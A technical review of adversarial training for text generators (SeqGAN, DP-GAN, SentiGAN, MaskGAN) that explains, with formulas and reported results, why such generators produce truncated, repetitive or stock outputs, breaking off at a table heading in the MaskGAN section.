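# Short, repetitive and generic outputs as generator strategies against text discriminators

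## How a discriminator's verdict becomes a reward for a text generator

Programs that write text often produce answers that stop early, repeat themselves or would fit almost any question. One explanation is that these answers score well in adversarial training, where researchers train the writing program to raise a score given by a second program that separates human text from machine text. A stock answer may raise that score without being a better answer. How far this explanation holds depends on how the score is computed and how it affects the writing program.

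A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words, characters or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. Given the text so far, the model computes a probability for every token, draws one at random according to those probabilities, appends it and repeats the process. The text ends when the model draws a special end-of-sentence token. Training can therefore make the model more or less likely to stop, just as it can change the probability of any other token.

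The generator is the model that writes. The discriminator is a classifier that reads a text and estimates the probability that it came from the reference data (usually human writing) rather than the generator. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced this pairing for images and compared the two models to counterfeiters and police.

A text generator usually starts with maximum-likelihood training. At each position in real text, training adjusts the generator to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over a whole data set, this maximises the sum of log q(x), where q(x) is the probability the generator gives to training text x. If the generator gives almost no probability to some text in the data, log q(x) becomes very negative, so maximum likelihood heavily penalises leaving things out, while the adversarial reward has no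 such penalty.

Maximum likelihood training has its own weakness, called exposure bias. During training the model continues only real text, but in use it continues text it has generated, so small errors can accumulate. This was the main reason researchers tried adversarial training on text.

### One round of SeqGAN

With images, the discriminator's gradient shows how to change each pixel slightly so that the score rises. Text offers no such small changes, because no token lies slightly to one side of "soup". Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *SeqGAN*, got round this by treating writing as reinforcement learning: each token is an action, and the discriminator's score for the finished sentence is the reward. They first trained the generator by maximum likelihood, then trained a discriminator on real sentences and samples from that generator. After that the following round repeats:

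1. The generator writes a sentence, one token at a time.
2. The discriminator scores the finished sentence. A score of 0.7 means an estimated 70% chance that the sentence is real.
3. The program works out what each token contributed. It keeps the sentence up to that token, lets a copy of the generator finish it several times at random, and averages the discriminator's scores for the completions. Suppose the sentence begins "the soup was" and four completions score 0.2, 0.3, 0.5 and 0.6. Then "was" has a value of 0.4 at that point. The last token needs no completions, since its value is the score of the sentence itself.
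4. A policy gradient step changes the generator's parameters θ by α · Σ Q(t) · ∇ log G(token t | earlier tokens), where G is the generator's probability for the token, Q(t) is the value from step 3 and α is a small step size. The step makes every sampled token more probable in its context, in proportion to its value.
5. After a set number of generator updates, the program draws fresh sentences from the generator, mixes them with an equal number of real ones and retrains the discriminator.

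In this first version, every sentence had a fixed length, such as 20 tokens in the tests on synthetic data, so the generator could not increase its reward by stopping early. That becomes possible only when the end-of-sentence token is among the choices being rewarded.

SeqGAN did better than maximum-likelihood training on the measures its designers chose. Seventy experts on Chinese poetry took its poems for human work 54% of the time, against 42% for poems from the maximum-likelihood model and 60% for real ones. In a synthetic test, Yu and colleagues generated the "real" data with a randomly initialised network, so they could compute how probable each generated sentence was under the true source. The average negative log-probability, where lower is better, was 8.74 for SeqGAN and 9.04 for the maximum-likelihood model. This second measure does not account for variety, so a generator that only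 repeated the source's single most probable sentence would get the best possible score.

### What an ideal discriminator measures

Write p(x) for the probability of a text in the data and q(x) for its probability under the generator. In the discriminator's training objective, text x contributes p(x) log D(x) + q(x) log(1 − D(x)). Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the result that Goodfellow and colleagues proved:

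D*(x) = p(x) / (p(x) + q(x))

The log-odds of this score, log(D*/(1 − D*)), equal log(p(x)/q(x)), the logarithm of the density ratio. An ideal discriminator's score therefore depends only on how often the generator produces a text relative to how often it appears in the data, not on how good the text is. A text that is equally frequent in both gets a score of exactly 1/2.

Suppose there are only two possible restaurant reviews. Text A, "the food is good", makes up 60% of human reviews, and text B, "the soup came cold", makes up the other 40%. After pretraining, the generator writes A 80% of the time and B 20%. The ideal scores are then 0.6/1.4 = 0.43 for A and 0.4/0.6 = 0.67 for B, with log-odds of −0.29 and +0.69. The stock phrase gets the lower score, even though people write it more often, because the generator overuses it.

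A discriminator that is close to ideal and retrained often enough lowers the reward for any phrase the generator overuses. This complicates the simple explanation that generators produce bland text because it fools the discriminator. If a generator keeps overusing a phrase, the cause must be an error in the discriminator, a delay in retraining it, or something other than the reward.

### The best response to a fixed discriminator

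With the two scores frozen, the generator's expected reward is 0.48 at the starting mix, 0.52 if it matches the human proportions, and 0.67 if it writes only B. With any number of texts, expected reward is the average of the scores weighted by q. An average cannot exceed its largest term, so the best response puts all probability on the highest-scoring text. Metz, Poole and colleagues (2016) conclude in *Unrolled Generative Adversarial Networks* that every generator update in standard adversarial training is a partial collapse towards a single point.

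Nothing in the objective discourages repetition. Goodfellow (2017) points out in *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* that each sample's reward does not depend on the generator's other samples, so the thousandth copy of a sentence receives the same reward as the first. In *Improved Techniques for Training GANs*, Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues (2016) traced collapse to this independence and proposed minibatch discrimination, in which the discriminator also receives information about how close a sample is to others in its batch and can use their similarity as evidence that the sample is generated.

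Mode collapse is a failure in which the generator concentrates on a few outputs or patterns out of the many in the data. According to Goodfellow, complete collapse to one output is rare, but partial collapse is common.

A generator's lack of variety does not prove that it fooled the discriminator, because even a flawless scorer would not prevent the problem. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, argue this for language models and arbitrary rewards. Even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text, maximising expected reward would still leave only the top-scoring text, or a few tied ones. They concede that in translation or summarisation one may want just the single best output, but they think the full distribution is still worth having, partly because it shows how uncertain the model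 is.

Training also favours texts that the generator already produces often. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (Sinha, Elango and Liu, 2026) shows that under idealised training the log-ratio of two outputs' probabilities changes at the rate qᵢaᵢ − qⱼaⱼ, where q is an output's probability and a is its reward minus the current average. If two texts earn the same above-average reward, the more frequent one therefore becomes more frequent relative to the other. Once every remaining text earns the same reward, all the a terms are zero and the ratio stops changing, so the formula does not support the paper's claim that collapse is inevitable. By then, however, the gap between the two texts has widened, in favour of the one that pretraining made more common.

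SeqGAN's objective contains no term for variety, but one can be added. In *Maximum-Likelihood Augmented Discrete Generative Adversarial Networks*, Che, Li and colleagues (2017) add a term for entropy, which measures how widely the generator spreads its probability. Language models more commonly use a penalty on KL divergence, which measures how far the generator has moved from its starting distribution q₀. Korbak and colleagues explain that, with penalty strength β and reward r, the optimal distribution is proportional to q₀(x) · exp(r(x)/β).

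*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes from this formula that the generator cannot collapse, since any text with some probability at the start keeps some at the end. That is true, but the remaining probability can be tiny. In the review example, β = 0.1 puts B at 73%, while with β = 0.02, text A appears in only about one sample in 37,000. *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* argues more generally that weak penalties, or equal rewards, tend to specify a concentrated target from the outset. With equal rewards, the formula keeps the starting model's proportions, however uneven they are.

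### Why retraining the discriminator moves the target

A real discriminator does not stay frozen. The table gives the ideal scores in the review example for different generators.

| Share of B in the generator's output | Score of A | Score of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.38 | 1.00 |
| 20% | 0.43 | 0.67 |
| 30% | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| 40% (the human share) | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0.29 |

If the generator moves in small steps and faces a new ideal discriminator after each one, the gap between the scores shrinks as B's share rises and disappears when the generator's mix matches the human one. Goodfellow and colleagues proved a general version of this result, assuming that updates act directly on the probabilities. Real updates act on the parameters of a neural network, where the proof does not apply. If the reward is the exact, up-to-date density ratio p/q, the expected policy gradient equals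 the maximum-likelihood gradient used in ordinary training, because weighting the generator's samples by p/q turns an average over its own text into an average over the data. Che and colleagues built their method on this identity. Collapse becomes possible when the ratio is wrong or out of date.

Suppose instead that the generator adapts fully before each retraining. It starts at 20% B and jumps to 100% B. The new discriminator scores A at 1.00 and B at 0.29, so the generator jumps to pure A. Then B scores 1.00 and the generator jumps back. It never settles on the human mix. Metz and colleagues compare this pattern to rock-paper-scissors. Goodfellow gives a minimal version in which one player changes x to lower the product xy while the other changes y to raise it. If both players take infinitesimal steps simultaneously, x and y circle the equilibrium forever at a constant distance.

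Metz and colleagues saw this on a toy data set of eight clusters arranged in a ring. The ordinary generator moved from cluster to cluster, covering only one at a time. When they computed each generator update by looking ahead ten discriminator updates, the generator soon covered all eight. In a harder test on images with 1,000 distinct modes and a small discriminator, ordinary training covered about 31 modes on average, and the ten-step version covered about 327. Yu and colleagues found a milder form of the problem in text. When they updated SeqGAN's generator many times between discriminator updates, it improved quickly at first, but then the discriminator began to give what they call a "misleading signal".

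### Strategies and inherited defects

Three kinds of output matter here. A truncated output ends before it covers what a reference text would. A repetitive output reuses the same words, either within one text or across many. A generic output, such as a safe phrase or a stock template, would fit almost any context. Strictly, mode collapse refers to repetition across texts. A single reply that loops on one word is a different fault, though a generator can also collapse onto such replies.

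The formula for D* suggests that these outputs need different explanations. People write short sentences and stock phrases, so p is large for them, and even an ideal discriminator will reward them until the generator overuses them. Almost nobody writes the same word twelve times in a row or breaks off after "the soup was". For such text, p is close to zero and so is the ideal score, so a high reward must come from a discriminator error.

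Calling an output a strategy means that adversarial training made it more frequent because it earned more reward than what the generator would otherwise have written. The policy gradient does this by making high-scoring text more likely, without any intention on the generator's part. An inherited defect, by contrast, was already present after maximum-likelihood pretraining, and adversarial training failed to remove it. That can happen when the discriminator scores the bad output and its alternatives about equally, or when the generator samples an alternative so rarely that it is never rewarded.

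If a dialogue model says "I don't know" to 30% of questions both before and after adversarial training, the habit is inherited. If the share rises to 60%, the phrase may have been a strategy, but the update rule can also make likely outputs more likely when the reward doesn't favor them. *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (Choshen, Fox et al., 2019) showed this with a simulated choice among 30,715 tokens in which every token earned a reward of 1. After a single update, average entropy fell from 2.9 to 2.85, because sampling mostly draws tokens that are already likely, and each draw raises the probability of the token drawn. In a full translation system with an informative reward, entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

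Choshen and colleagues suspected that this sharpening also accounted for much of the reported gain in translation quality. *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation* (2021) disputes this. As in Choshen and colleagues' study, a constant reward sharpened the distributions in its experiments, but translation quality got worse, or at a lower learning rate rose by a negligible 0.09 points on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations. Showing that a stock phrase was a strategy therefore takes a count of how often it appears, plus either the discriminator's scores for the phrase and its alternatives or a comparison run with a constant reward.

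## Safe phrases and stock templates in dialogue and review writing, 2015–2018

Conversation models gave stock answers, or safe phrases, before anyone trained them against a discriminator. Li, Galley and colleagues (2015), in *A Diversity-Promoting Objective Function for Neural Conversation Models*, trained a generator by maximum likelihood on 20 million pairs of lines from film subtitles to produce the second line of each pair from the first. For the question "How old are you?" it ranked "I don't know" first and "I'm fine" second, with "Twenty-five" much further down. For "what is your name?" it ranked "I don't know" above "My name is Robert."

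People often say "I don't know", but this generator produced it far more often. The phrase appears in 0.45% of the training sentences, while four strings ("I don't know", "Oh my god" and two longer evasions) made up 32% of the generator's output. The two figures measure slightly different things, but the gap is far too wide for that to explain it.

Li, Galley and colleagues attribute dialogue models' generic replies partly to the distribution of conversational data. "I don't know" is a plausible answer to nearly every question, while specific answers vary so much that each has a low probability. Asked their age, for example, one person says twenty-five and another says eight. Suppose 10% of people answer a question with "I don't know" and the other 90% give 900 different answers, each with a probability of 0.1%. A generator that learned these probabilities perfectly would still assign "I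 don't know" a hundred times the probability of any other answer.

Some of the blandness came from searching for probable replies. A program that draws replies at random will say "I don't know" 10% of the time, as it should, but one that always picks the most probable reply will say it every time. The subtitle generator used beam search, which looks for a highly probable sentence by keeping a set of promising partial sentences (here 200) at each step. On Twitter conversations, a cruder search that took the most likely token at each step gave more varied text, with 0.148 distinct word pairs per generated word, compared with 0.107 for beam search.

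The remedy in the 2015 paper also works at this stage. For a message S and a candidate reply T, the program picks the reply with the highest value of

log p(T | S) − λ log p(T)

where p(T) is the probability of the reply regardless of the message and λ sets the strength of the correction. "I don't know" has a high p(T), so it loses ground to replies that are likely only after this particular message. On the film data, distinct word pairs per generated word rose from 0.0136 to 0.066. The correction has a cost, because ordinary grammatical sentences also have a high p(T), and the program tended to choose ungrammatical ones instead. Li, Galley and colleagues therefore applied the penalty only to the first few words of a reply.

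A second version lists probable replies, then reorders them by how well each one predicts the message. It avoids most of the bad grammar but can only choose from the list, and every reply on it is often bland. On 1,000 Twitter messages, judges preferred this version to the uncorrected generator by a modest margin. They had been told to favour specific replies over generic ones, so the result is better evidence of specificity than of general quality.

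### A discriminator as a critic of dull replies

Neither version changes the generator, which still gives "I don't know" too much probability. Adversarial training seemed able to correct this. *Neural Approaches to Conversational AI* (2018), a survey of the field, explains that a generator that always replies "I don't know" is easy to catch, because most people don't reply that way all the time, so the generator has to move away from the phrase to fool the discriminator. This agrees with the formula for the ideal score, which falls as the generator overuses a text. There was also some early evidence for it. In *Adversarial Evaluation of Dialogue Models*, Kannan and Vinyals (2017) trained a discriminator on suggested email replies, and it gave lower ranks to the most common ones, such as "Thank you!"

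Li, Monroe and colleagues (2017) built the full system in *Adversarial Learning for Neural Dialogue Generation*. Their discriminator reads the reply along with the two preceding lines of dialogue, so it can give a low score to a reply that ignores the conversation as well as to one that sounds unnatural. Before using the score as a reward, the program subtracts a baseline, a prediction of the generator's usual score at that point, so a reply that does worse than usual becomes less likely.

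Assigning one reward to a whole reply can penalize words that good and bad replies share. After "what's your name", both "I am John" and "I don't know" start with "I", and punishing the second reply as a whole also punishes that first word. Li, Monroe and colleagues therefore estimated a separate reward for each word, either by sampling five random completions, as in SeqGAN, or by training the discriminator on unfinished replies. Sampling completions was slower but worked better.

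To measure progress, the researchers trained a separate evaluator and recorded how often it misclassified each system's replies as human. A score of 0.5 would mean the evaluator did no better than chance. The likelihood-trained generator with beam search scored 0.037, and the mutual-information reranker from 2015 scored 0.073. The best adversarial version scored 0.098, so the evaluator still identified its replies as machine-generated about nine times in ten.

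Random draws from the likelihood-trained generator scored far higher, at 0.372, although many of the replies were incoherent or irrelevant. They passed as human partly because they resembled lines taken from some other conversation. In a further test, an evaluator could tell the adversarial system's replies from randomly chosen human lines with 95.2% accuracy, but managed only 67.9% for the random draws.

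Human judges gave clearer support to the adversarial system. Three judges compared replies to 200 messages and preferred the adversarial system in 62% of cases and the mutual-information system in 18%. For simulated three-turn conversations, the figures were 72% and 10%.

These judges rated general quality, and the paper has no count of safe phrases before and after adversarial training. To reduce dull replies in both the adversarial and the ordinary systems, the researchers also removed replies of fewer than five words from the training data, gave less weight to replies made of common words, and penalised repeated words when generating. Safe phrases still appeared after adversarial training. For the line "somebody probably flushed their pet snake down the toilet", both adversarial versions replied "i don't think so", while the likelihood-trained generator wrote "i'm sure the dog will be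 here soon."

### Stock phrases in generated reviews

*Diversity-Promoting GAN* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2018) offers much better evidence, because it reports how varied the text was with and without adversarial training and also examines the discriminator's scores. The experiments used Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses (1.4 million training examples), Amazon food reviews (400,000) and film dialogue (1.8 million), with 12,000 test examples for each. For the reviews, the generator received the opening sentence and wrote the rest, up to six sentences. For the dialogue, it received two lines and wrote the next.

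Maximum likelihood training again overproduced common words and patterns. "The" made up 4.2% of words in real reviews and 7.1% in generated ones, "and" made up 3.2% and 4.6%, and "was" made up 1.5% and 5.3%. The higher share of "was" fits the generator's reliance on templates, which are frequent sentence patterns reused with small changes, such as "Food was mediocre, but the service was great."

Xu and colleagues compared this generator with three kinds of further training. The first used SeqGAN's method, with a classifier as the discriminator. The second used the same policy gradient without a discriminator and rewarded overlap with the reference text, measured by BLEU. The third, their own DP-GAN, gave a reward for each sentence, each word, or both. The table shows the number of words each generator wrote and the number of different three-word sequences among them, in thousands.

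| Training | Yelp: words | Yelp: sequences | Amazon: words | Amazon: sequences | Dialogue: words | Dialogue: sequences |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 151.2 | 6.6 | 176.1 | 3.5 | 81.1 | 6.3 |
| BLEU reward | 131.1 | 5.5 | 124.5 | 3.5 | 97.9 | 5.5 |
| SeqGAN | 140.5 | 6.1 | 217.3 | 4.6 | 83.4 | 6.5 |
| DP-GAN, sentence reward | 438.6 | 15.7 | 467.6 | 7.6 | 112.2 | 8.5 |
| DP-GAN, word reward | 271.9 | 29.0 | 279.4 | 18.4 | 79.4 | 11.4 |
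| DP-GAN, both | 406.8 | 49.6 | 383.6 | 26.3 | 97.3 | 19.1 |

SeqGAN barely changed the generator's variety on Yelp or in dialogue. On Amazon it produced more text and more distinct sequences, but the number of distinct sequences per thousand words was about the same as before (21 against 20). The number of different sentences followed a similar pattern, going from 3,900 with maximum likelihood to 3,600 with SeqGAN on Yelp, from 2,600 to 3,200 on Amazon, and from 4,100 to 4,500 in dialogue.

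DP-GAN's totals are harder to compare because longer text has room for more distinct sequences. On Yelp, it wrote 2.7 times as many words as the likelihood-trained generator. Per thousand words, the combined reward still produced about 122 distinct sequences, against 44 for the likelihood-trained generator. The sentence reward alone produced only 36, so it mostly added more text of the same kind. Dialogue gives the clearest comparison, because DP-GAN with the word reward wrote slightly less than the likelihood-trained generator and still produced 81% more distinct sequences.

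Three annotators then ranked the outputs for 200 inputs on each task, without knowing which system had produced each output. The table gives average ranks, where lower is better.

| Training | Yelp: diversity | Yelp: overall | Amazon: diversity | Amazon: overall | Dialogue: diversity | Dialogue: overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 1.73 | 1.89 | 1.81 | 1.93 | 1.84 | 1.87 |
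| BLEU reward | 2.59 | 2.22 | 2.48 | 2.24 | 1.85 | 1.75 |
| SeqGAN | 2.40 | 2.12 | 2.37 | 1.97 | 1.71 | 1.64 |
| DP-GAN | 1.23 | 1.51 | 1.25 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.55 |

"Diversity" here meant how much specific information a text gave. By that standard, SeqGAN's reviews were worse than those from maximum likelihood, though its dialogue was a little better. DP-GAN ranked first on both measures in every task. It was more fluent than maximum likelihood on all three tasks but usually less fluent than the other two systems. The annotators agreed well on diversity (a correlation of 0.76) but poorly on relevance (0.27), so the relevance rankings deserve little weight.

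The likelihood-trained generator, the BLEU-trained one and SeqGAN all continued the opening "Excellent service, clean, nice ambience" with "Food is very good." DP-GAN's continuation said that the chicken and beef were delicious, but it also said that the food was good, the service was great and the reviewer would recommend the place to anyone. Its text has more detail, but much of the extra length consists of templates.

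### A reward near zero for everything

Xu and colleagues attributed SeqGAN's poor results to an overly accurate discriminator. After ten passes through the training data, the discriminator could tell real reviews from generated ones with 98.35% accuracy on Yelp and 99.63% on Amazon, so it gave nearly everything the generator wrote a score close to zero. "Love it!" received practically the same reward as the more informative "Both had the brisket and it was delicious". This problem is called reward saturation. It occurs when a discriminator gives nearly the same score to texts of different quality, so the score no longer guides learning.

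Sentences that differ in novelty can also get nearly the same score at the top of the scale. Xu and colleagues give an example in which a fairly novel sentence scores 0.997 and an extremely novel one scores 0.998. The low end matters more for SeqGAN because most of its generator's text scores there.

A score near zero for "Love it!" need not be a mistake. If the generator writes the phrase fifty times as often as people do, the ideal score is 1/(1 + 50), or about 0.02. But the sentence about the brisket scored no higher. A generator learns to replace one phrase with another when the second scores higher, so these scores did almost nothing to encourage the switch. The discriminator's high accuracy alone does not prove that its scores are useless, since 0.001 and 0.003 differ by a factor of three and training could in principle magnify the difference. The scores for these two sentences are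 stronger evidence, although they are only one pair.

Li, Monroe and colleagues had encountered the same problem in dialogue. When the generator got worse by accident, the discriminator identified nearly all its replies as machine-generated. The rewards then marked those replies as bad without indicating what a good one looked like, and the generator had almost no chance of finding one by random sampling. Within a few hours, its predictions of real text had become drastically worse. They therefore alternated adversarial updates with ordinary maximum-likelihood updates on human replies. This kept training stable, but the maximum-likelihood updates used the same objective that had produced the safe phrases.

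DP-GAN uses a language model as its discriminator instead of a classifier. The model assigns a probability D to each word given the words before it, and the generator's reward for that word is −log D, so less predictable words receive larger rewards. A word with probability 0.5 receives 0.69, one with probability 0.01 receives 4.6, and one with probability 0.0001 receives 9.2. The reward has no upper limit, and common phrases still receive small but different rewards.

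Training adjusts this discriminator to give a low average reward to generated text and a high one to real text. If the generator keeps writing "Food is very good", each word becomes easy to predict and gets a low reward. The sentence reward is the average of its word rewards. For each word, the combined version multiplies that average by the rewards of that word and every later word in the sentence, then adds up the products. This sum may itself have favoured longer sentences.

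Random words are also hard to predict, so the design could reward nonsense. Xu and colleagues expected training on real text to prevent this, but the objective does not guarantee it. The objective sets target scores for words that people and the generator use at different rates, but it barely constrains the scores of garbled text that neither produces. The fluency rankings suggest that this did little harm. One likely reason is that DP-GAN's generator also trained on human text, with updates weighted by the same novelty reward. This training gave the generator a second way to learn unusual words, and the published comparison does not separate its effect from that of the new discriminator.

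### An ideal discriminator and a clumsy generator

Saturation is a practical failure, but even a discriminator with perfect scores can let the generator keep overusing a safe phrase. The following figures are hypothetical.

Suppose one generic reply makes up 10% of real replies, and 900 specific replies make up 0.1% each. The generator can always write the generic reply correctly. When it tries a specific one, it garbles the sentence 60% of the time and otherwise produces one of the 900 at random. The reward is the ideal score D*, which is zero for garbled text because people never write it.

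If g is the generic reply's share of the generator's output, the reward for that reply is 0.1/(0.1 + g). The specific replies make up 0.9 of the real data and 0.4(1 − g) of the generator's output, so the reward for a successful attempt at one is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.4(1 − g)). Only 40% of attempts succeed, so the average reward per attempt is 0.4 times that.

If the generator uses the generic reply at the human rate of 10%, that reply gets a reward of 0.50 and a specific attempt gets 0.29 on average, so the generator gains by using the generic reply more often. At a share of 50%, the generic reply gets only 0.17 and a specific attempt 0.33, so the generator gains by using the generic reply less often. The two rewards are equal at a share of 23.5%. Training would settle there, at more than twice the human rate, if the discriminator were replaced with a new ideal one after every small change to the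 generator.

The result depends heavily on skill. If a fraction s of specific attempts succeed, the balance lies at g = 0.01 + 0.09/s.

| Specific attempts garbled | Share of the generic reply at balance |
|---|---|
| 0% | 10% |
| 30% | 14% |
| 60% | 23.5% |
| 80% | 46% |
| 90% | 91% |

When more than about 91% of specific outputs fail, the generator does best by producing only the safe phrase. Generating better specific text would solve this problem, and adversarial training may improve that ability over time. But a generator that has already settled on the safe phrase has fewer specific outputs to learn from.

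The generator overuses the generic reply because D* can never exceed 1, so an occasional success cannot make up for many failures. If the reward is the density ratio instead, rarer successes each receive a larger reward, which exactly offsets the failures. The generic reply then receives 0.1/g and a specific attempt receives 0.9/(1 − g) on average, where g is the share of the generator's replies that are generic. These rewards are equal when g is 10%, whatever the generator's skill. Che and colleagues used the same reward to connect adversarial training with maximum likelihood.

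### A phrase that pays or a phrase that nobody corrects

A safe phrase can thus survive adversarial training in two ways. In the worked example, it is a strategy that scores higher than the generator's riskier, more specific attempts, so it should become more common, at least until it reaches the balance point. In a saturated system, it is an inherited defect that persists because no alternative scores higher. All the scores should then be similar, and the phrase's frequency should change little.

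The DP-GAN data suggest that SeqGAN's generic phrases came from the generator it started from. SeqGAN's text was about as varied as that generator's, and "Food is very good" appeared both before and after adversarial training. "Love it!" also scored no better than the sentence about the brisket.

On Yelp, SeqGAN produced 8% fewer distinct sequences than maximum likelihood training, and annotators found its reviews less specific. For one input about spicy food, SeqGAN began with "Love it!" while the likelihood-trained generator did not. But the BLEU-trained generator, which had no discriminator, also wrote "Love it!" for that input and lost even more variety on Yelp. This suggests a cause in the training method, such as the tendency Choshen and colleagues found for policy gradients to make likely outputs more likely. Counts of distinct sequences also don't measure how often any one phrase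 appeared.

He and Glass (2019), in *Negative Training for Neural Dialogue Response Generation*, measured how often dialogue models gave their most frequent reply when they chose the most likely word at each step. With adversarial training, the share rose from 4.4% to 4.7% in technical support chats about Ubuntu and from 37.4% to 49% in telephone conversations from the Switchboard collection, but fell from 20% to 18.8% on film subtitles. The most frequent human reply made up 1.1% of the Ubuntu test set, 10% of the Switchboard set and 0.47% of the subtitle set.

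The first two results again look like an existing tendency that training did not correct. The third could be a phrase that the discriminator rewarded, but He and Glass did not report the discriminator's scores for it. Their own explanation is that the update still raises the probability of replies the generator samples, so it is not enough to stop the generator from producing them. Choosing the most likely word at each step can also magnify a small change in probability, because a reply that was a close second becomes the output once it is slightly more likely than the first.

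A discriminator can reduce safe phrases when its rewards are informative. In *Improving Conditional Sequence Generative Adversarial Networks by Stepwise Evaluation*, Tuan and Lee (2018) trained several systems on film dialogue and counted general replies, defined as the top 10% of responses from the likelihood-trained model. That model produced 115,688 of them, SeqGAN produced 92,273 (20% fewer), and their own system, StepGAN, produced 51,318. StepGAN's discriminator gives a score after every word and averages the scores, and the generator uses the individual scores as rewards. The version in this test also gave more weight to early words, which often determine whether a reply will be generic.

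The definition may overstate the fall somewhat, because it counts only the original model's most common replies and would miss any stock phrases that a new system developed. Human judges did rate the new replies as more informative, with scores of 42.6 for maximum likelihood, 56.4 for SeqGAN and 60.4 for StepGAN. But because a safe phrase is hard to get wrong, using fewer of them also helped lower the share of replies that fitted the message, from 50.5% for maximum likelihood to 46.3% for SeqGAN and 45.0% for StepGAN.

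### Penalising the generator's favourites

*SentiGAN* (Wang and Wan, 2018) trained generators to write short positive or negative reviews. It replaced the reward D(x) with a penalty, 1 − D(x), which the generator tries to minimise. Wang and Wan argue that this discourages repetitive "safe" text, because the penalty adds the text's own probability q(x) to the loss and so favours smaller probabilities.

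That argument does not hold for the exact objective. Over all possible texts,

Σ q(x)(1 − D(x)) = 1 − Σ q(x)D(x)

because the probabilities q(x) always add up to 1. Minimising the total penalty is therefore the same as maximising the total reward, and the best response to a fixed discriminator is still to write only the highest-scoring text. Any gain in variety has to come from training on a limited number of samples. SeqGAN's update tends to strengthen whatever the generator already writes often. A penalty does the reverse: it makes every sampled text less likely, and it acts most often on the phrases that turn up most often.

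The results are consistent with such an effect. Wang and Wan scored diversity by how little each sentence overlapped with its closest match among the others, so higher scores mean more variety. On film reviews, a likelihood-trained model scored 0.691, SeqGAN 0.641 and a single generator with the penalty 0.711. Using two generators, one for each sentiment, raised the score to 0.741. Real reviews scored 0.753. The first three systems ranked in the same order on beer and product reviews. SeqGAN was less varied than maximum likelihood on every data set, unlike in the DP-GAN tests. The paper does not give the discriminator's scores for the repeated text, so SeqGAN may have lost variety because it repeated phrases that the discriminator scored highly, or because sampling sharpened its output distribution.

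He and Glass simplified the idea by dropping the discriminator. Their program keeps a running count of the model's replies and lowers the probability of any reply whose share passes a threshold, while ordinary training on human replies continues. On Switchboard, a threshold of 10% cut the share of the most frequent reply from 37.4% to 12.4%, and a threshold of 1% cut it to 9.8%, about the human level. Raters preferred the new replies in 36.4% of comparisons and the old ones in 18.3%. When the threshold was too low, however, the model began to write long, ungrammatical sentences, and some of its more varied replies were unrelated to the message.

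## Repetition in the first adversarial text generators, 2016–2018

Some generic outputs, such as "I don't know" and "Food is very good", are things people say, but the first adversarial text generators also repeated themselves in ways that people don't. The repetition ranged from mild, with captions that each looked normal but closely resembled one another, to severe, with a single letter filling a whole line.

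### Captions that resemble one another

The mildest form of repetition is noticeable only when someone reads many samples together. "A woman is riding a bike on the street next to a bus", a SeqGAN caption quoted in *Language GANs Falling Short* (2018), could easily be a person's description of a photograph. *Texygen* (Zhu, Lu and colleagues, 2018) introduced Self-BLEU to detect this kind of repetition. Self-BLEU computes a BLEU score for each generated sentence, using the generator's other sentences as references instead of human-written ones, and averages the results. A higher score means less variety.

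Zhu and colleagues compared six systems on photograph captions from the COCO dataset, with 10,000 for training and 10,000 for testing. All six began with maximum-likelihood training, and five then had adversarial training. MaliGAN, by Che and colleagues, bases its reward on the density ratio. RankGAN ranks sentences against one another instead of classifying them as real or generated. LeakGAN passes the discriminator's internal features to the generator while it writes. TextGAN trains its generator to match the feature distribution of real sentences. The table gives scores for word sequences of up to five words.

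| Training | Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | BLEU against unseen human captions |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 0.408 | 0.189 |
| MaliGAN | 0.437 | 0.159 |
| SeqGAN | 0.489 | 0.180 |
| RankGAN | 0.618 | 0.156 |
| TextGAN | 0.746 | 0.207 |
| LeakGAN | 0.780 | 0.230 |

Every adversarial system was less varied than maximum likelihood. MaliGAN, whose reward comes closest to maximum-likelihood training, lost the least.

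The two least varied systems also had the highest BLEU against human captions. *Sequence Generation with Guider Network* (2018) suggests that LeakGAN got its high score by collapsing onto some good samples. A generator that wrote one excellent caption a thousand times would score very well on BLEU. Zhu and colleagues found that a grammar-based score also tended to favour the more collapsed systems, perhaps because they had learned only a few sentence structures. However, RankGAN lost variety and had the lowest BLEU of all, so repetition did not always lead to a high score.

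Self-BLEU is also limited as a measure because sentence length affects how much two sentences can overlap, and LeakGAN tended to write long sentences and TextGAN short ones. The scores also depend heavily on the test. For sequences of up to four words, SeqGAN scored 0.670 in *Texygen* but 0.278 in *Sequence Generation with Guider Network*. There, RankGAN was barely less varied than SeqGAN, at 0.288, while LeakGAN was still much less varied, at 0.689.

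A generator can collapse in this way without a discriminator. *Neural Text Generation* (2018), a survey with its own experiments, reports that generators trained by policy gradient to maximise BLEU directly produced text that shared "one single pattern", and attributes this to training settling on a local optimum.

### Filling in blanks with MaskGAN

In *MaskGAN*, Fedus, Goodfellow and Dai (2018) tried to reduce collapse by giving the generator an easier task. They removed words from a real passage, usually in a continuous block, and trained the generator to fill the gap using the text on both sides. Because much of each passage is real, the generated text is also harder to detect, and the discriminator is less likely to score every output near zero. When all the words are removed, the task becomes ordinary text generation.

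MaskGAN's discriminator estimates the probability D that each token is the original one, and the generator's reward for that token is log D. A token with a probability of 0.9 receives −0.11, while one with a probability of 0.05 receives −3.0. The program adds the rewards of later tokens to each token's own reward, giving less weight to those further away. This discourages tokens that score well at first but lead to a poor continuation. As in the dialogue system of Li, Monroe and colleagues, the program also subtracts a baseline. Another network, the critic, predicts this baseline, which reduced the variance of the updates by about a factor of ten.

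Fedus and colleagues compared MaskGAN with the language model they started from and with MaskMLE, the same in-filling network trained only by maximum likelihood. For this test, all three wrote whole passages without any starting text. The table shows what percentage of their word sequences were unique.

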